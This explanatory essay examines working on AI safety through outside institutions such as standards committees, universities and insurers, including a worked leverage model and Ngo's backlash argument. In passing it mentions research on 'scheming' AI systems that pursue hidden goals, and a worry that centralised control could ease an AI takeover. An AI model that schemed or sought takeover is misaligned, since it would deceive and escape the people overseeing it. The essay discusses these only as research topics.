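# Pursuing AI safety through institutions outside the field

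## What it means to work through institutions outside the field

AI safety is the effort to prevent or reduce the harms of AI, from faulty decisions today to catastrophes that far more capable systems might cause. Most people who do this work are at AI companies, non-profit research groups or organisations that campaign for rules on AI. Others work through institutions whose main purpose is something else, such as universities, think tanks, standards committees, courts, insurers, churches, unions and newsrooms.

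Two engineers might both worry that a company will release a dangerous AI system because nobody tested it properly. One joins an AI safety laboratory, where she designs tests, runs them on new models and publishes the results. Her colleagues share her worry, and her employer exists because of it. The other applies through her country's standards body to join JTC 21, the committee that the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021 to draft technical standards for the EU's AI Act. Its members come from industry, academia and civil society, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these standards, so many of her colleagues will have joined for reasons quite unlike hers. *Generative AI and international standardization* (2025) counts more than 140 experts on the committee and perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 more in the national committees behind it.

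If her text survives, it can affect many companies. Once the Commission has approved a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a product that complies with it gains a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities who think the product breaks the law have to prove it. A clause on testing could therefore change how firms work even if they have never heard of AI safety. But the standards now in preparation cover systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. For general-purpose models, the kind that worries most AI safety researchers, the Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice instead. The engineer's work on the committee may therefore improve many products without affecting the kind she had in mind.

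### Direct work and adjacent institutions

Direct work on AI safety means technical safety research, or advocacy and policy work that people carry out openly in the name of AI safety. People can also work through an adjacent institution, which is an established body outside AI research and the AI safety organisations. Its decisions affect how companies build and sell AI or how governments control it.

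*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, contrasts direct work with "fieldbuilding", which means recruiting and training people for AI safety. Working through outside institutions differs from fieldbuilding because it relies on people who may never join the field.

The field's border is also less clear than the example of the two engineers suggests. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, and they argue that this view doesn't fit how safety researchers and organisations talk. On the simple view, both engineers do AI safety. They differ in whose name the work carries, which affects who trusts it and who attacks it, and in who makes the final decisions about it, which determines how much of the original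 aim survives.

Adjacent institutions differ in what they can do to an AI company:

| What the institution does | Examples | How its work reaches AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Produces knowledge | Universities | Findings and graduates that companies and regulators draw on |
| Advises | Think tanks | Briefings for officials, and staff who move into government |
| Sets rules | Standards bodies, courts | Technical requirements, and rulings on who pays for a harm |
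| Prices risk | Insurers | Premiums, exclusions and conditions of cover |
| Moves a public | Churches, unions, newsrooms | Pressure from members, workers, readers and voters |

Only some of these institutions can compel a developer to act; the rest have to persuade. A court can order a company to pay, but only after somebody sues. An insurer can influence a developer only if the developer wants or needs insurance. A university can't compel anyone and no longer has much of a lead in research, so what it can still offer is mostly its standing. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes safety research moving to AI companies and to non-profits that have more resources than universities and work faster.

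The rows also overlap. The European Trade Union Confederation provides the secretariat for its *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which reports on JTC 21, so a union body is also involved in standards work. Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI clauses in their contracts were trying both to set a rule and to influence the public.

### Joining, funding, founding, allying

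Working through institutions outside the field can mean joining an existing institution, funding one, allying with one, or founding a new body inside another field. These approaches leave the host with very different amounts of independence, but discussions tend to conflate them.

A person who joins a host institution takes on its procedures. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Standard Setting* explains that the European standards organisations are independent of the EU institutions and have to bring different stakeholders together, and a newcomer with strong views about AI does not change that. An organisation that takes part with "liaison" status has even less influence. It can join the discussion, but Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Now that the AI Act has been politically agreed, what's next?* points out that only national standards bodies vote on new European standards. Joining therefore leaves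 the host independent, at least while the joiners are few and are not all paid by the same outside donor. A large group of newcomers can strain a host even if they share no common purpose. A presentation on the website of the Council of the EU lists a large number of experts new to drafting standards among the "issues to navigate" at JTC 21.

When a donor funds a host institution, the host keeps legal control, but its practical independence depends on how much of its budget the donor supplies. StandICT.eu, the EU's support scheme for standards experts, has paid over €7 million to more than 900 of them, according to the European Commission. That is about €8,000 each, too little to give the scheme much control over them. For cases of heavier dependence, Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, proposes asking whether any other funder could take over as majority funder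 if the main one withdrew. He recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked what their largest donor would think of a plan. Lewars runs an advisory service for donors and admits the conflict of interest, but the test is sensible, and it applies to a law faculty or a newspaper as much as to a safety non-profit.

Founding an institution is different because there is no host yet. Suppose donors who worry about AI set up a research institute for actuaries, the people who calculate risks for insurers. The founders choose the first staff and the first questions, so the safety aim starts out intact. But insurers may not treat the institute as one of their own. It starts without independence, which will be hard to earn while its founding donors pay most of the bills.

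Allies agree on a particular demand but keep their own boards, budgets and aims. This leaves the host more independent than any other form of engagement does, but it also means the field cannot steer its allies. *The Flood*, Leicht's essay on political spending over AI, describes the broad American coalition that formed to defeat a moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht judges that most of the coalition's members, including child-safety groups and labour unions, would never accept a deal that gave up state laws in return for narrow AI safety provisions.

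In practice, programmes mix these forms. The Tarbell Fellowship, which 80,000 Hours lists as fieldbuilding, trains writers in AI journalism and pays them a stipend while they work in professional newsrooms. The writer joins an outside institution with the fellowship's funding, and the newsroom presumably still edits the copy. The question of who pays whom also applies to fellowships that place AI specialists in government.

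### How the field grew, and why it looked outward

AI safety's origins explain much of the interest in outside institutions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* dates the community to the early 2000s and finds its foundations in effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (roughly, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions) and the study of existential risk. Members met on web forums, read the same books and took career advice from the same sources.

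Large-scale funding came later, mostly from one source. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, began funding the area in 2015. It claims to have "jumpstarted" the field, chiefly with the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving, 2025). This is a funder's account of its own success, but the field's growth is consistent with it. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand by 2025. A second large funder, the FTX Future Fund, launched in 2022 and dissolved after the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt.

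Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), whose figures are often best guesses from public information, lists Coefficient Giving as donating $409 million in 2025. The next largest funder on its list, Longview Philanthropy, gave $60 million. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* guessed that only about a quarter of philanthropic money had been available to groups outside the main funder's remit, which included political campaigns and projects that Open Philanthropy had judged not good enough.

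Outside institutions are appealing in these conditions because they have their own income, members or customers who did not come through effective altruism, and reputations that predate the argument over AI. The main funder, Coefficient Giving, also saw the problem of concentration. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argued that additional donors would help build a more effective coalition.

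People inside the field have also criticized its insularity. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, conducted about two years earlier, in which this was among the main complaints. One respondent, the former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher Richard Ngo, worried that outsiders could not easily tell the field's stated motives from a pursuit of power. The sample was tiny and included only insiders, but it is telling that insiders made this criticism. In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, Stephen Casper argues that safety is not a property of a model, and that the heavy stress on technical alignment (making a system pursue the goals its developers intend) suits AI companies, which stand to profit from the methods they call necessary.

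*A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up national institutes or programmes. Private money is also coming from a wider range of funders. For 2026, Manifund expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, $200 million from Longview and $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, though the last figure also covers catastrophic risks other than AI. A shortage of funders is therefore no longer much of a reason to work through outside institutions, but a shortage of independent funders can still be one, since the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI.

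*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats the spread of community members into industry, academia and policy organisations as how one community keeps its influence over the whole discussion of AI. A critic may therefore see a safety advocate's move to a think tank as extending that community's influence, even if the advocate sees it as a way out of an insular group.

### How this differs from mass mobilisation and from lobbying

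Mass mobilisation means recruiting people individually into a new movement about AI. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes protests and hunger strikes by activists who had lost patience with the field's "inside game" of jobs in laboratories, government and think tanks. Turnout has been small. Transformer estimated that a march in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

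Unions and churches already have members, who joined for wages or for worship. These organisations have ways of deciding what to say on their members' behalf, and can discipline or remove an official who goes too far. A protest movement has much less control over who acts in its name. In April 2026, police arrested a man over a firebomb attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The activist group PauseAI had to condemn the attack publicly because the suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages in its open chat forum. But a movement built around AI will keep talking about AI, while a union has no particular reason to do so once its members' jobs are secure.

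Working through outside institutions is therefore not the same as playing the inside game. It includes holding a seat on JTC 21, which is about as far inside as one can get, as well as giving a sermon, which is not inside at all.

Lobbying under the AI safety name targets the same officials that a think tank might brief. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* describes two ways to lobby, which are persuading decision-makers directly and raising public concern to put pressure on them. Lobbying has worked, at least for a while. Transformer credits insiders with a part in the Biden administration's October 2023 executive order on AI and in testing and transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act. It also notes that the Trump administration rescinded the order and that the EU was preparing to weaken and delay the Act.

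Lobbying differs from the adjacent route in whose name is on the request. When an AI safety group buys advertisements against a bill, everybody knows whom to oppose, and Leicht thinks this is easy because the field is concentrated in only a few organisations. If a standards committee or an insurer asks for the same safeguard, the request carries the name of an institution that most politicians have no quarrel with. It is hard to say how long that advantage lasts once people notice who is behind the request, and finding out takes several kinds of evidence.

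### What the evidence can and cannot show

Argument is the easiest kind of evidence to produce, and there is plenty of it. A good argument describes a mechanism and the premises it depends on, such as that developers need insurance and that insurers can tell a safe developer from an unsafe one. But argument alone can't establish how large the effect is. Many of the people making these arguments also recruit for the field, advise its donors or fund it. They may still be right, but their involvement is a reason to check each premise separately.

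History can show that something is possible and roughly how long it took. *The emergence of cooperation*, an article by the political scientist Adler, is a favourite example. It credits a community of scientists and strategists with a key role in creating the ideas behind nuclear arms control agreements. Such comparisons suffer from selection bias, because historians rarely write about expert communities that persuaded nobody. The nuclear case also differs from AI because governments controlled the weapons, whereas private companies build most advanced AI.

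Case reports show more clearly than history who joined which body, what they asked for, and what resulted, but they can't show what would have happened otherwise. If the engineer at JTC 21 proposes a clause on testing and it appears in the final standard, another member might well have proposed it without her. Her account would also be hard to check, because ongoing standards projects are subject to confidentiality requirements, according to ETUC's newsletter.

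Surveys record what people believe or say they believe, and the results depend on who answers. When Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in AI safety, over 60% named a specific fieldbuilding project among the most important factors in their choice of path. The sample did not include people who were put off by the same projects. 80,000 Hours, which reports the figure, concedes that such people are hard to survey.

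Experiments can supply the missing comparison. A researcher can show the same statement about AI to two randomly chosen groups, tell one that it comes from a bishop and the other that it comes from an AI safety organization, and attribute any difference in trust beyond chance to the messenger. But participants usually see the message once and answer within minutes, so these studies don't test whether they would still trust the bishop after seeing advertisements against him or hearing journalists ask who funded his statement.

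## The argument from leverage, and what delay and dilution do to it

The main argument for working through adjacent institutions starts from their size. A finance ministry, a state university system or a large insurer has far more staff and money than the whole AI safety field, and it will make decisions about AI whether or not anyone who worries about catastrophe works there. In steps, the argument runs:

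1. Large institutions already hold authority, staff and money that affect how companies build, sell and use AI.
2. A small change in what one of them does can exceed what a small field achieves alone. If a regulator with 3,000 employees puts 1% of them on testing AI systems, it has created a team of 30.
3. Few people who worry about the most serious risks work in these institutions, so one more makes a larger difference there than at a safety laboratory.
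4. Some people who now do direct work, or plan to, would therefore achieve more by going elsewhere.

These institutions clearly have authority. The claim about small changes needs more care, because the size that makes a 1% change valuable also makes it hard to bring about. A newcomer at the regulator has to persuade a manager, who has to find 30 posts in a budget that other departments want too. People who argue from leverage usually estimate what an institution could do and spend less time on how anyone would get it to act.

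The evidence that few safety-minded people work in these places is also thin. In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht imagines a world in which safety organisations had scattered across the political spectrum, and observes that in this one they remain tightly clustered. But this doesn't tell us how many individuals in ministries or insurance firms are concerned about AI safety. If few are, the reason may be discouraging, for example that these institutions don't reward the work.

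A related argument is that safety work does not end when a model leaves the laboratory that built it. *The factory-gate fallacy* uses this argument to reject the belief that people who understand AI safety should mostly work at the few laboratories that build frontier models (the most capable ones). *Don't just aim for frontier labs* similarly argues that every organisation adopting AI should have people directly responsible for its safety. This is convincing for harms that arise in use, such as a hospital applying a diagnostic system to the wrong kind of scan. It is less convincing if the worst danger is a model that does damage during training, before any other organisation has adopted it.

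### A worked example

The numbers below are purely illustrative. They show how the argument behaves and measure nothing.

Suppose ten people doing direct work each add 1 unit of safety benefit a year, for a total of 10. Now suppose all ten enter adjacent institutions instead, where eight never gain real influence and the other two gain it after three years. From then on, those two each move 30 units of institutional effort a year. Only part of that effort serves the purpose they came with, because colleagues, managers and lawyers reshape every proposal. Fidelity is the share of the original safety aim that survives. At a fidelity of 0.25, each of the two delivers 7.5 units a year, or 15 together.

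After t years, direct work has produced 10t units. The indirect route has produced 60f(t − 3), where f is fidelity and t is greater than 3. The totals are equal when

t = 18f / (6f − 1)

At a fidelity of 0.25, the two influential people catch up with the ten direct workers at year 9, and at 0.5 they catch up at year 4.5. At 1/6, both groups deliver 10 units a year, so the influential people never make up for their three-year delay. Below 1/6, they fall further behind every year.

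The break-even date is very sensitive to fidelity when fidelity is low. A drop from 0.5 to 0.25 delays break-even by four and a half years, and a further drop to 0.2 delays it by another nine. Hardly anyone considering a job at a ministry could estimate the fidelity of their future work to within 0.05.

The break-even year is proportional to the delay. If influence takes five years to arrive instead of three, break-even at fidelity 0.25 moves from year 9 to year 15. Some earlier movements waited decades for results. If only one of the ten gains influence, the indirect route yields 7.5 units a year at fidelity 0.25 and never catches up.

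The example favors the indirect route by assuming that influence lasts. Suppose the two people lose it after five years, because the government changes or they take other jobs. At fidelity 0.25, their total stops at 75 units in year 8, when direct work has reached 80. But a binding rule can stay in force after the person who wrote it has left, which is a reason to prefer institutions that make rules over those that give advice. The example also assumes that failure loses only the direct work the two people would have done, whereas backlash could push the result below zero.

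### How much rests on the time left

Whether nine years is a long time depends on when AI systems become dangerous enough for the work to matter, and forecasts disagree widely. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher, which is a goal rather than a neutral prediction. In July 2026, the community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median of 2050 from its expert panel for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100. Its definition of AGI is demanding, requiring a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert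 is substantially underestimating progress.

These milestones differ, so the dates aren't rival answers to one question. They do give a sense of the range. If the ten people start in October 2026, the totals come out as follows:

| Route | Break-even | After 2 years (2028) | After 6 years (2032) | After 24 years (2050) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work | – | 20 | 60 | 240 |
| Indirect, fidelity 0.5 | Year 4.5 | 0 | 90 | 630 |
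| Indirect, fidelity 0.25 | Year 9 | 0 | 45 | 315 |
| Indirect, fidelity 1/6 | Never | 0 | 30 | 210 |

If the work has to be finished by 2028, the indirect route delivers nothing at any fidelity, because nobody taking it will have gained influence by then. With a 2032 deadline, whether it beats the direct route depends on fidelity. With a 2050 deadline, the indirect route is well ahead at a fidelity of 0.5 and clearly ahead at 0.25, but it is still behind at 1/6, because the host institution keeps too little of the aim for the extra time to make up the difference.

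Few people are certain of one date, and averaging over several can mislead. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in three years or in 24. At fidelity 0.25, direct work produces an average of 135 units of safety and the indirect route 157.5, although the indirect route produces nothing if AI arrives in three years. These averages treat a unit as equally valuable in both cases. But if AI arrives in three years, far less work of any kind will exist by then, so each unit may be worth more. If a unit is worth three times as much in the three-year case, direct work comes out ahead by 165 to 157.5.

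### Universities as the test

Universities are a good test of the argument because many of the people are already there and someone has tried to count them. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2020 by a PhD student who declares the conflict of interest. It uses a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation built from a chain of guesses, to conclude that academics in nearby areas make a contribution of at least the same order of magnitude as the dedicated field's.

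The calculation starts with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. It then estimates what share of their work is relevant:

relevant share = (S × SL) + (C × CS × SL)

S is the share of AI work that aims at the safety of present systems, and SL is the fraction of that work that also helps with the long-term problem. C is the share that aims to make systems more capable, and CS is the fraction of capability work that is also short-term safety work. Robustness is the post's example of that overlap, since a system that noise can reliably break is both unsafe and not very capable. The author values a unit of academic work at 80% less than a unit of work aimed explicitly at AGI.

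The dedicated field was much smaller. The author found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for this research, since late 2018, and thought 37 of them worked on it full time. A review of the 2019 literature covered about 110 researchers. The estimate also leaves out industry, other academic disciplines and the best-known university safety centres, which the author counts as part of the dedicated field.

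After the 80% discount, 84,000 academics are worth 16,800 dedicated researchers. They match a field of 110 if only about two-thirds of 1% of their work is relevant. On these inputs, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to argue that the relevant share is almost zero or that the 80% discount is much too small.

Several commenters chose the discount. One gave the post roughly a 30% chance of being about right on the relative contributions, but argued that alignment probably needs really focused attention and that people trying to do something else will rarely help with its core problems. They credited the dedicated field with about 70% of the work, weighted by value. That implies a severe discount. If 5% of academic AI work were relevant (an arbitrary figure), 4,200 academics would be producing less than half as much as 110 dedicated researchers, and each academic would contribute about 1%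 as much as a dedicated researcher.

Another objection is that much academic work speeds up capabilities at least as much as safety, so its net effect could be neutral or harmful. The post's spot check doesn't settle this. Its author listed nine relevant academic contributions from about two decades, such as inverse reinforcement learning (inferring what someone wants from how they behave), then named two pieces of the dedicated field's 2019 work as more significant than any of them. The author later judged that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". That seems about right if the argument is only that academia's contribution isn't negligible.

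The exchange also contains a better argument for leverage than the estimate itself. A commenter who signs as Vojta thought that when researchers work on a relevant topic without knowing about the risk, anywhere from 10% to 98% of the value could be lost. At 98%, academics contribute very little today, but getting one of them to aim at the problem could multiply the value of their work by 50, whereas at 10% it would hardly matter. The objection that academic work is badly aimed therefore weakens the claim about what universities already contribute but strengthens the case for trying to change them.

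It's much less clear that anyone can change the aim and keep it changed. Explainability research, which tries to make a model's decisions understandable to people, has grown enormously. A commenter who deploys AI systems in hospital radiology clinics believed that over 90% of it has very little value for understanding how models work inside, because most of it aims to increase users' trust. If that guess is correct, fidelity in this area is below 0.1, and the worked example never breaks even. This is only one practitioner's impression, but it shows how a topic can grow in universities while the part that matters for catastrophic risk stays small.

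Money can have the same problem. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, another forum post, argues that AI safety should become a respected academic field because peer review forces researchers to produce concrete results and academia is how the world tells knowledge from quackery. A critic replied that if a donor endowed a professorship in AGI safety, the university would take the money, let its professors do what they were going to do anyway, and add "AGI safety" to the press release. The critic thought funding a particular project under a particular professor was more promising, because a donor can judge it on its merits. The author eventually agreed that people should choose between universities, companies and non-profits case by case.

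Speed also counts against universities. Another commenter on the same post thought academia might solve alignment in 100 years, but that the world needs a solution in ten. Money is a further constraint. Transformer reports that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, and that the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. A university group can still do theory, study openly available models or check other people's claims, but it can't easily run experiments that only a developer can afford.

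The premise of scarcity has also weakened since 2020. 80,000 Hours notes that safety research now appears regularly at top AI conferences, and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that the subject is "super, super hot" and has no shortage of students. The 2020 post had already suggested that ordinary academic incentives such as prestige might eventually produce more safety work than the dedicated field. If students take up safety without encouragement, an extra junior academic adds less than the leverage argument implies, though an extra supervisor who understands the problem may still add a lot.

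### What insularity costs

Another argument for opening up the field doesn't depend on moving a large institution. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer in December 2025, argues that the field escaped academia's slowness by building its own system for training, funding and publishing, but gave up scrutiny and the trust it would have inherited from academia. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so this criticism comes from close to the field's centre.

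The loss of scrutiny is visible in particular research programmes. Language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model computes its answers, rarely engage with mainstream academic venues and so reinvent existing methods. The article also cites a paper that compares work on "scheming" AI systems, which pursue hidden goals, with research on ape language from about 50 years ago. The paper warns that a small, overlapping group of authors who already expect dangerous behaviour may read too much into ambiguous results. It treats the risk of scheming as serious and calls for better evidence for that reason.

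Outside scrutiny doesn't have to wait for anyone to rise through an institution, an advantage the worked example misses. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. He meant it as a complaint, since three months is a long time at the frontier. But it is much shorter than three years, and a researcher can keep doing direct work while she waits for the review. That review may be poor, though. Transformer describes overworked computer science reviewers passing the job to ChatGPT, often enough that a major conference extended its ethics policy to condemn the practice.

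Transformer's April 2026 follow-up, *The AI safety movement needs normies*, extends the criticism beyond universities. It argues that AI safety has traditionally excluded the public by design, and that advocates may have to give up some control of their narrative to benefit from wider anger about AI. In the terms of the worked example, this is advice to accept lower fidelity in return for a larger effect. The trade works only if fidelity stays high enough for the larger effect to outweigh the loss, and the people giving up control can't be sure where that threshold is.

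Insularity also turns away people whom outside institutions would value. In the comments under *New talent is coming to AI safety*, one reader had heard from several people trying to move into the field that they had been judged "too rigid and rule-bound". Another complained that many jobs favour start-up experience even though people learn the same skills elsewhere. These are anecdotes, but a person who seems too rule-bound for a young non-profit might do very well on a standards committee, and the field may be losing the recruits who could make the indirect route work.

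### When support work pays

Some critics think the field already does too much indirect work. In 2025 an advocate in Washington used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to estimate that the United States had 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers on AI governance and 55.75 advocates trying to persuade the government to act, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. The count excluded technical researchers, government employees and most professors. The advocate kept the list private and had an obvious interest in the conclusion, since most of the field's institutional donors had declined to fund the advocate's own organisation.

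The argument from this ratio is that support work is valuable only in proportion to the central work it supports. A surveyor is worth having on a building site with 1,000 workers, but on a site with two, the second person should be putting up walls. In a simple model, suppose each of A advocates achieves 1 unit alone, and each of R researchers raises every advocate's output by a fraction b. Total output is A(1 + bR). One more advocate adds 1 + bR, while one more researcher adds bA, so the researcher adds more only if advocates outnumber researchers by more than 1/b. With 56 advocates and 200 researchers, another advocate adds more, however useful the research is.

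The model assumes that only those 56 people use the research, but a congressional aide or a regulator can read a paper without an advocate bringing it to them. An advocate would reply that they mostly don't, and the meetings described in the same essay support this. At least five congressional offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. But if a researcher goes to work inside a regulator, the regulator's own staff can use her analysis, and there may be thousands of them. A then becomes large, and the same arithmetic now favours support work, provided that those staff are working on the problem she cares about.

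Adjacent institutions can also do central work themselves. The advocate ranked activities by their distance from the goal of changing AI developers' incentives. Passing or enforcing a law is at zero, lobbying for a law is at one, drafting a bill for lobbyists to promote is at two, commenting on other people's proposals is at three, and general theory is at four. The advocate accepted that insurers, auditors and members of standards committees might belong at zero if developers need insurance or accreditation, or if there are strong norms about following industry standards.

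On this ranking, the objection hardly applies to a court or to an insurer whose cover developers need. It applies fully to a university institute that publishes overviews of AI risk, and to a think tank whose reports nobody turns into a proposal. It does not apply to technical research at all. If nobody knows how to make a very capable system safe, finding out is central work, and a computer science department can do it as directly as a laboratory can. The 3:1 ratio is therefore an argument against one kind of indirect work, and is very little help in deciding whether safety-minded people should stay out of other institutions.

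### Who could go

The worked example counted ten lost direct workers against the indirect route. That overstates the loss if the field trains more researchers than it can employ. Clay (2025), in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, counted over 20 full-time fellowships that prepare people for AI safety and knew of only three for non-researchers, none of which accepted more than 2% of applicants. Clay argues that the imbalance reinforces itself, because young people see research programmes and conclude that research is the way to enter the field, and alumni of those programmes then find it easier to convince employers that they share the mission, even for jobs in management or policy.

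The claim that the field needs other skills more rests on a small survey. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* questioned 25 people who attended a meeting of effective altruism leaders. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated leadership and strategy 6.8 on average and philosophical training 3.0. Government expertise and media experience were also near the top. But the question was about the whole effective altruism movement over five years, not AI safety. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and the organisers had chosen attendees with a particular focus on branding and funding. A shorter version sent to other organisations drew seven responses.

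In the same survey, the median respondent rated outreach to current policymakers as five times as valuable as outreach to top-20 universities, and outreach to friendly media as 5.5 times as valuable. Rethink Priorities cautions that the meeting's emphasis on communications and fundraising may have influenced these answers. The answers show that some leaders believe the leverage argument, but they aren't evidence that it is true.

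A newer review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), gives a more mixed picture. It projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026 and finds that the shortage is of senior researchers who could supervise them. So the field can have both too many aspiring researchers and too few experienced ones. If only four of the ten people in the worked example would have found research jobs, the loss from sending all ten elsewhere falls to 4 units a year. At fidelity 0.25, the indirect route then breaks even shortly after year 4 instead of at year 9, and the fidelity below which it never catches up drops from 1/6 to 1/15.

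The people the field can most easily spare are also the least likely to gain influence quickly. A recent graduate who joins a ministry will spend some years taking instructions. If only one of the ten succeeds, break-even is delayed to about year 6.5, even though the field loses less by their leaving. Experienced people would do better, but the field is short of them, and training can't always produce the right mix of skills. A former civil servant who commented on Clay's post thought an organisation can, with difficulty, teach a technical person to lead, but can't teach a non-technical leader the mathematics.

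It is also unclear what government and policy employers want. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* identifies 15 to 20 fellowships for governance and policy roles, some of which did not fill all their places, perhaps because too few applicants met the basic requirements. Its author found no public account of hiring needs in this area more detailed than a 2023 post, and was less certain about policy work than about any other part of the job market.

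## The argument from political backlash

The worked example left out backlash, the organised opposition that an attempt to gain influence can provoke. It can target the people or funders behind a proposal as well as the proposal itself. Supporters of the adjacent route hope that a university or a standards body will attract less backlash than an AI safety group would. This could work if opponents object to how safety advocates pursue influence. But if they object to the policies, or are fighting about AI because it has become a widely contested issue, working through another institution may only delay the backlash.

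### Ngo's three claims

Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, blames much of the opposition on how the field pursues influence. He claims that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power, whatever its members intend. His examples include raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, withholding research and models, and favouring people who worry about AI risk when hiring and awarding grants.

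Every effective group does some of this. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote the post, thinks the safety community does more of it than most advocacy groups because its members reason from consequences, feel unusual urgency and focus on elites. Environmental charities and trade unions also raise money, lobby and recruit young people, and Ngo gives no figures to show that they do it less, so his comparison is an impression. His argument, though, requires only that outsiders can see the pattern but not the motive behind it.

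Ngo next claims that the world has strong defences against anyone who seems to be gathering power. People often judge a policy by how it would shift the balance of power and discount the arguments for it, because people who want power usually have good arguments ready. His examples of backlash include criticism of billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism about AI safety, disputes over whose values AI systems would follow, and a movement to accelerate AI through open-source models.

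From the New World's *The Past and Future of AI Safety* is an example of this backlash. It points to the movement's wealthy donors and attributes lawmakers' worries to "one-sided narratives" from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy funded. This kind of attack can work on readers who have no opinion about the risk itself. The suspicion also exists outside politics. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher, told Transformer that academics used to regard the safety community much as they would someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

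Last, Ngo claims that strategies based on gaining power will become riskier as AI becomes more important. People who took advanced AI seriously early could easily gain a lot of influence because few others wanted it. As the stakes become obvious, the safety community will be competing with people who are extremely good at winning power struggles. An advocate who got a ministry post unopposed in 2022 should not expect the same reception now.

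Ngo thinks people easily overrate the harm of bad publicity, and that avoiding it often does more harm than the publicity would. He doesn't conclude that safety advocates should avoid backlash whatever the consequences, but he worries that its harms accumulate and make both sides more tribal.

### What his remedies favour

Ngo suggests putting more weight on legitimacy, through work that informs the public or prevents AI from concentrating power in a few hands. This favours adjacent institutions that make decisions openly. Courts publish their reasons, for example, and readers can check one newspaper's story against another's. Ngo's suggestion gives little support to private briefings of officials by experts paid by donors the officials have never heard of.

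Ngo also recommends valuing general competence above present concern about AI. He expects capable people in charge to notice the dangers on their own as AI systems improve. On this view, a foundation that wants a safer regulator should help it hire good engineers, whatever their opinions about AI. Favouring candidates who already share the foundation's worries is among the behaviours that Ngo says provoke backlash.

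In a later edit, Ngo suggested that the most important remedy in practice might be to give up the idea that it is one's job to "ensure" that AI goes well. People who think this way try to control others, because others might spoil the plan. Their attempts backfire, which worries them more, so they seek more control. Ngo would instead have people make contributions that help if the rest of the world cooperates.

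This conflicts with the argument from leverage. In the worked example, the indirect route succeeded only if enough of the original aim survived inside the host institution, and the obvious way to preserve that aim is to keep some control over what the host does. Ngo advises giving up that control. Someone who follows this advice can still give a standards committee a well-designed test, but has to accept that the committee may weaken or reject it. The indirect route then attracts less hostility, but its results are less predictable. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often competent institutions reach sensible conclusions on their own, and Ngo is more optimistic about this than most people who design placement programmes.

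### How Ngo's view hardened

By 2025 Ngo was arguing that the community had become big enough to do serious damage by accident. A failed start-up mostly hurts its investors, but a movement that influences national regulation can leave a country worse off. He worried, for example, that centralising control over AI might make it easier for an AI system to take over, and that bad rules might obstruct safety techniques. He wanted people with good character in sensitive positions, because politics has few clear boundaries and a strong sense of duty can lead people badly astray. The risk of accidental damage is also a problem for the leverage argument, because an institution with 3,000 employees amplifies a newcomer's mistakes as well as her insights.

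Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, goes much further. It is about AI companies rather than adjacent institutions, but they are the largest trial so far of sending safety-minded people into powerful organisations in the hope of steering them. Ngo describes how alignment researchers at OpenAI helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Several also worked on WebGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. The work had a safety rationale at the time, but ChatGPT then drew many billions of dollars into the race for more capable systems. Ngo tells similar stories about DeepMind and Anthropic, and calls the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization".

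Paul Christiano, whose writing shaped much of the work at OpenAI, has disputed part of this. He argues that the feedback method was not very important to ChatGPT. Nobody can test how the decade would have gone without the safety researchers. Ngo isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he is confident that people who keep achieving the opposite of what they intend can't be trusted with great power.

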